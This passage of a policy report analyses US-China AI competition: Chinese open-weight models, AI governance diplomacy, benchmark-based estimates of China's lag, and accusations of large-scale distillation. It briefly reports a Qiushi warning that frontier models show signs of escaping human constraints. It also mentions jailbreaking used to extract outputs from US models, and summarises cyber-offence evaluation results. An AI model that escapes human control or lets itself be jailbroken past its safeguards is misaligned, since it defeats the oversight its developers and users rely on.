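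This protectiveness has not extended to training methods. The Commission notes that China's leaders have put much less pressure on companies over how they train models than over which chips they use, and that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu all face accusations of large-scale distillation. Self-reliance has so far meant freedom from American suppliers, and has not required Chinese companies to stop learning from American models.

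### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Companies have commercial reasons to give away the product they spent most to build. Sun argues that when chips are scarce, it makes sense to release the model and compete on efficiency. Customers who download a model run it on their own hardware, so the developer needs fewer chips to serve them. Zhou emphasises price, and is clearly pleased that cheap open models threaten the profits of more secretive American companies.

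The government encourages developers to release their models openly, though it did not design the practice. Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in March 2026 that Chinese models were leading the world's open-source ecosystem, and promised more support. The AI Plus initiative encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. A related policy, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, aims for a globally leading open-source ecosystem. Openness also helps Chinese diplomacy, because the State Council can point to models that anyone may download when it describes AI as an "international public good."

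Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves developers such as Alibaba free to keep their models closed, and a company might well do so if it could earn more by selling access. Beijing could also decide that some models are too dangerous or too valuable to release.

By the autumn of 2026, China's government had shown little sign of seeing its best models mainly as weapons. Zhipu has published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Zhou boasts beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. A single test is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking. But a government that saw its models mainly as weapons would be unlikely to let foreigners download one that its own commentators praise for this ability.

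### A world organisation in Shanghai

China presents itself abroad as the country that wants to share AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at its Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to USSC's *Intelligent everything*. A month later, the State Council said in AI Plus that it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. It also wants common technical standards and help for developing countries that lack computing power and skilled staff.

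China had also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026 Xi announced that WAICO had been established, based in Shanghai, and called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings. This aid is modest compared with a data centre, but it is useful to governments that could not build a frontier model.

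*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, supports this appeal with World Bank figures. A few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry, and most developing countries have little say over the rules. The article also contrasts Western governments, which start from individual rights, with developing countries, which care more about a fair chance to develop. It presents the Chinese government's preferences as those of most of the world and omits that China is the only country besides the United States with a large share of the leading models.

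Trump has left China to argue for a UN role in governing AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said again days later that the UN should have a central role. China gives up little by taking this position, since it can expect support from many developing countries at the UN, which has no means of inspecting Chinese laboratories.

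American talk of a race also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the Shanghai conference in 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's complaint, reported in Transformer, but it describes the effect expected in a security dilemma.

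### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He makes a similar point in the title of his article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He thinks the real race is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who describe it as a contest with China gain investment or lighter regulation by doing so.

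Some American history supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so her agreement with him adds little, but the Altman story comes from the New Yorker and does not depend on either of them.

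His claim is about superintelligence, and it is much weaker when applied to all rivalry over AI. China's 2017 plan already aimed at world leadership in AI, and the new five-year plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Americans did not invent this rivalry, though they may have invented the idea that Beijing has the same goal as they do.

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer notes that AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan does call for research into paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. AI Safety in China calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina that the phrase is missing from the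 government's programme for 2026, and concludes that officials see AGI as worth pursuing but not urgent. These documents are good evidence of what Beijing tells its ministries and provinces to do, because careers and budgets depend on them, but they would not reveal a secret project.

China's AI companies sound more ambitious than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some Chinese developers were also talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That distinction may not matter much if self-improvement works, since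 a company could then reach superintelligence without aiming for it. But founders talk this way partly to attract investors and staff, and their hopes do not represent the state's.

Bank of China has announced AI investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), and Triolo reports that some large banks want to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. American companies will spend about five times the Bank of China figure in 2026 alone. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the spring, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and a race to AGI.

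But China could want to race and still spend little. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but could not buy enough chips would spend in much the same way, on domestic chipmakers and efficiency, while waiting for supply to improve. Spending figures are therefore better evidence that no huge project exists today than of what Beijing would do with a million more chips.

How China allocates its chips would be better evidence of whether it is pursuing a national AGI project. Transformer finds no concerted effort by the state to gather computing power in one place, which such a project would need. The computing network that Schaefer describes brings chips under common management, but it spreads many customers' work over many sites instead of devoting them to one enormous training run. The planners also want to explore building "ultra-large" clusters, and reserving one for a single developer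 would be a serious sign that policy had changed.

China's military plans are strong evidence of an arms competition, but they do little to show that China is racing to build superintelligence. The People's Liberation Army is moving towards what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, direct unmanned weapons and support commanders' decisions. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the new five-year plan makes this transition a priority and emphasises autonomous systems and networked information. An army can want these things without believing in superintelligence, and most of them need reliable, specialised systems more than they need the world's best general model.

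Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China's government had no crash programme for superintelligence in 2026. Rendall and colleagues point out that American policy has not looked much like an all-out race either, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is weakest on Chinese companies, several of which now want to build self-improving AI, as American companies are doing. Beijing could also change its mind quickly, and it would then have capable laboratories to use.

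### What Xi means by human control

In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He said much the same to Trump at the White House in September, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, had already told reporters in March that AI must serve people and remain under their control. That same week, the chairman of a large Chinese cybersecurity company warned that AI could escape human control.

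In November, Qiushi went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an AI going through an "intelligence explosion" might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some may take the warning as the journal's own view, and notes that Qiushi did not ask anyone to slow down. Only five months earlier, Yang had written in Hongqi Wengao that AI was a tool of production with no will of its own, and that the panic about machines replacing people came from not understanding the technology.

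American sceptics doubt that such statements would bind China. Four days before the Shanghai speech, NIPP (2026), a national security think tank in Virginia, argued that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape their obligations. If that is right, Beijing would probably sign a promise about human control and ignore it. In May, Bessent had objected to China having any part in writing the rules, saying that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

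Others ask which humans Xi wants to keep in control of AI. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" and that its more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. If they are right, the Party could consider even an AI that obeyed its users perfectly to be out of control if those users were dissidents.

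Hours before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. His claim about China is not supported by the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent misuse of AI together. The two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and Xi and Trump discussed it again when they met in Shenzhen in November.

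The sceptics are right that Xi has so far given up nothing to back his words. He did not offer to delay or limit any Chinese model, and he put his call for human control next to a complaint about other countries' security policies. But the Party's obsession with control is also a reason to take him seriously. Rulers who fear losing power to their own citizens have at least as much reason to fear losing it to a machine, and they could want to prevent that without trusting Washington or caring about the rest of humanity. The five-year plan does not yet reflect any such fear, as the only specific AI dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

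## How far behind the leading US models are rivals?

In April 2026, Stanford University researchers wrote in their annual AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Two weeks later, CAISI (2026) put China's best model about eight months behind. Stanford compared scores and found Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead, while CAISI calculated how long ago an American model had reached the Chinese model's level. A gap in months is harder to calculate, but it is more useful for judging the assumption that China will match American models, because that assumption is about time.

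### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or faults in real software, that testers give to many models. No benchmark covers everything a model can do, and some are much harder than others. CAISI combines benchmark results using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that simultaneously estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty. CAISI treats the models as the students.

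Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*. The chance *p* that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It gives each subject equal weight, so a subject with many benchmarks does not dominate the result.

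CAISI then expresses ability in points, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, so it succeeds once in eleven tries, or about 9% of the time. On an easy task that the stronger model solves 99% of the time, the weaker one still succeeds 91% of the time. The same gap in ability therefore looks much larger on a hard test than on an easy one.

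CAISI converts points into months by plotting record-setting models by release date and fitting a straight line for each country. A Chinese model's lag is roughly the time since the American line passed its score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 1,260 points by April 2026, so American models gained 460 points in about eight months.

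In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, the time a Chinese company will need to match today's best American model. The two are equal only if both countries keep improving at the same steady rate. American officials who expect China to catch up within months are talking about the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure until China has caught up.

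### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It performed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had shown it matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

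Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, followed with GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cyber operations it was similar to Opus 4.6, then four months old. The table gives CAISI's scores for both Chinese models and for GPT-5.5.

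| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | – | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74% | 75% | 79% |
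| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The mathematics tests barely separate the models any more, because all three score at least 95% on them. Most of the eight-month lag comes from the first three rows. PortBench is private and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so developers could hardly have trained their models on the answers. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, and by 34 on PortBench. Memorised answers may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but PortBench is also harder. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified and 60% on PortBench.

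The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons overlap because the open models it chose as the strongest, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, are both Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber operations. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

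The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The higher one comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used few of them.

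These estimates do not show how long open models will take to match the leading closed models of spring 2026. The open models had caught up with closed models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### Kimi K3 in general rankings and cyber tests

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as the largest DeepSeek model. It immediately became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking by the evaluator Arena, in which people vote on web pages built by different models. The Decoder gives K3's rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the runner-up.

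K3 also came third, behind those two models, in an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the American lead as "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

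A week after the announcement, the American and British institutes published the results of joint cyber tests, in which K3 did much worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two of the tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which gives control of the target.

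Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the final stage, full code execution, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 tasks and the best American models achieved on an average of 20.

The second test simulated an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes, so K3 did less than half of the work. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times.

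One success in ten tries could still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each try had an independent 10% chance, ten tries would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But ten tries is a small sample, so K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

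The security company Irregular reached similar results with different tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's long attack scenarios. Publicly evaluated closed models began solving them in early 2026, so K3 was roughly half a year behind on this measure. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real systems.

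### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement about K3 comes from the choice of tests. scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two indexes, comparing the model with both the nearest American models and a trend line. One index, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory and accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Arena's votes and Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark give different results again.

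| Measure | Kimi K3's lag at release |
|---|---|
| Arena votes on web pages | None (first place) |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend line | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch index, trend line | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

K3 is strong at programming but has large weaknesses elsewhere, which a single overall score hides. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its score to office-style agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. Moonshot's own results covered 35 benchmarks, but none tested cyber operations, biology or advanced mathematics. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. It also suggests that distillation may have contributed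 to K3's weakness in cyber operations, because Anthropic blocks its models from answering advanced hacking requests.

Developers can also tune a model for popular tests. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot did this with K3 and that it made the model worse at less familiar tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, but K3's results on less common tests are consistent with his suspicion.

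A lag in months also depends on how the American frontier advances. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be correct because progress comes in jumps. An open model may match a four-month-old closed model just after a much more capable closed model has come out.

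Testers also have to decide how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, a model may use before they stop it. CAISI gave each model the same token budget for a given test, which favours models that reason more briefly than K3 does. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that K3's published scores all come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. He estimates that K3 is at least four months behind overall, and his best guess is six.

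The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models, however. AISI estimates that one full run at its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 runs with the Chinese model. Giving models equal token budgets is a fair way to compare their abilities, but it understates how useful a cheap model is to an attacker who can afford many attempts.

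Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without the instructions that Zhipu supplies for mathematics, its scores fell by 5–10%. UK AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Both institutes tested American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Their comparisons therefore reflect the capabilities available to American companies, which are greater than those available to ordinary customers.

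Estimates of the gap are often less certain than headlines suggest. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings use several benchmarks. scaling01 gives K3 a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The frontier usually takes nearly four months to advance by the width of that interval, so the difference between estimates that put K3 four months behind and six months behind may fall within the uncertainty.

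Most estimates count from the day a model becomes public. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their best models in July because the rules for releasing them were unclear, which would have made K3 seem closer than it was. China may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 believes that American companies test theirs for longer before release, and that this could add about a month to the real gap.

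### Who does the measuring

CAISI is part of the US government, and UK AISI is part of the government of a close US ally. An American agency could want to show that the United States is ahead, or it could exaggerate China's progress to win money and attention. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, published its formula, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. But outsiders cannot check PortBench, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst, because its questions are secret.

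People outside government get estimates similar to CAISI's, which is the best reason to trust its figure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Both figures estimate general ability, and Chinese models can be much closer on particular tasks.

What CAISI publishes has become a political issue. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, included a censorship test. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7% when they asked in English. CAISI's published evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no such results, although Trump's AI Action Plan directed the agency to study the subject and publish its findings as appropriate.

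Representative Ro Khanna complained about this in an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Censorship scores have no bearing on how capable a model is. Citing press reports, Khanna also wrote that CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports", a more serious complaint for anyone who relies on the agency's estimates of the gap. If officials choose which assessments to release, the published ones may give a misleading picture of China's progress.

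The letter also describes disarray at CAISI. Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, lost his job as its head after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Some publication continued. The K3 results appeared in July, and the institutes updated them in August.

### Countries other than China

China has come closer to the United States than any other country has. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, though Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135. China's DeepSeek R1 had reached 139 in January, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 147. The French model trailed o3 by roughly 12 points, or about ten months at 14 points a year.

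This result is old, covers a single model and has a wide margin of error, so it is a poor guide to where Mistral stands now. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so. For now, the assumption that a rival state will match American models applies only to China.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

Comparing scores gives the smallest estimates of the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 9% in May and 6% in June. The figure fell to around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

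These percentages are a poor measure of how many months China is behind, because the same gap in ability looks smaller on easier tests. The percentage gap can shrink as the tests become too easy for both countries' models, even if China is no closer in months. Chinese companies have clearly made fast progress, but a fall from 9% to 3% does not mean that two thirds of the American lead has disappeared.

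China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. It quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considers Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu has no obvious reason to play down Chinese models, and CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show much the same pattern.

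Other sources estimate a longer lag. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) estimated a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which may be consistent with Mozilla's estimate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the gap in September, and both stressed how uncertain they were about where AI is heading (Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

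Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months in general ability, with a shorter lag in everyday programming and a longer one in the hardest mathematics and cyber operations. The trend is less clear. UK AISI found that open models were catching up in cyber operations, but Edwards and Emberson found that the overall lag of open models had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

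Projections suggest that the gap may be longer than backward-looking figures imply, so defenders may have more time. In July, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, the estimate was March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Based on the faster trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, it was late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the announcement. These projections depend on estimated scores and on the trends staying linear.

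All of these estimates also assume that American companies keep advancing as they have been. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government deciding whether to slow down needs to know instead how the gap would change if American companies did so.

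## How rivals catch up, and whether export controls slow them

The effect of an American slowdown on the gap depends on how Chinese companies have been keeping up. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China produces for itself (chips, researchers and data) from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks that developers buy to train their models, espionage, engineers who return home, and the use of American models to speed up Chinese research. The US government can do little about China's own resources, but it can try to cut off the American ones, and it tried harder in 2026 than it had before.

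### Papers, people and stolen weights

The easiest way to catch up is to read published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public 2017 paper. Competitors also learn from seeing that something works. OpenAI kept the training method behind o1 secret, but the company showed that a model gets better at mathematics when it reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. However, the leading American companies no longer publish most of their methods, and readers of a paper don't get the data, failed experiments or computing power behind a result.

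Engineers know some of what published papers leave out. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and which promising shortcuts fail, so hiring them can spare a company a lot of trial and error. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, and an engineer who moves to a company with few chips cannot use all of it.

A thief who copied a model's weights would get much more at once, including any abilities the developer had kept from the public. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move in a little over six hours. Estimates of the gap in months would then mean little, because the thief's country would have the model within days. That country would still need chips to run the model and would not learn from the weights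 alone how to build the next one.

In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, Trump told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The defence secretary and the NSA director are to develop protective measures with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. That wording leaves out companies that don't want to take part. The memorandum covers attempts to replicate models as well as to steal them, and the main accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 have been about replication.

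### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, gave distillation its name in a 2015 paper about making large models smaller. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. At some point in a sentence, a large "teacher" model might give "doctor" a probability of 60% and "nurse" 30%. A smaller "student" model can learn to reproduce those probabilities, which contain more information than the one word a human author wrote.

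Customers of an American model usually see only its finished text, so Chinese developers mostly use a cruder method. They ask the American model many questions, keep the best answers and train their own model to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

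That is very little data for AI training. It could be useful because Qwen had already learned a great deal of language, mathematics and programming, so the examples mainly had to train it to work through a problem. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

A teacher model can provide training material other than answers to questions. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams. Alibaba researchers had earlier used OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

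Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. A student model also learns little about tasks its teacher refuses to perform. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation works best when the user wants one skill in a small, cheap system. This suits armed forces, which often need a model that does a particular job on their own computers. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had distilled American models for this purpose. A state can therefore gain a militarily useful skill without matching a frontier model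 overall.

### The accusations of industrial-scale distillation

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the complaint official in a memorandum, NSTM-4.

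Kratsios wrote that foreign groups, mostly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection (quoted in Asia Times). He also accused them of jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) notes that he also acknowledged that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals.

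A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill with stronger measures. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it would make the government assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also called for the White House to go further, with specific accountability mechanisms and a policy that dealt with distillation and access to chips together.

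In June Anthropic added Alibaba to its list. SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, collects Anthropic's figures in its October paper, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Alibaba figure covers almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, so a company trying to detect distillation has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

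Many of these requests go through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a customer is. SCSP cautions that using one does not prove a customer is distilling, and an engineer in China might use one just to get help with ordinary code. But Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which looks more like systematic collection than like individual engineers choosing a tool.

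These counts all come from Anthropic and measure how much Chinese companies took from Claude, not how much they learned. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens, a very small fraction of a large model's training data. A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a lot, as the Shanghai project suggests. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

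### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's conduct "a heist".

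A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts also called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China's government insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

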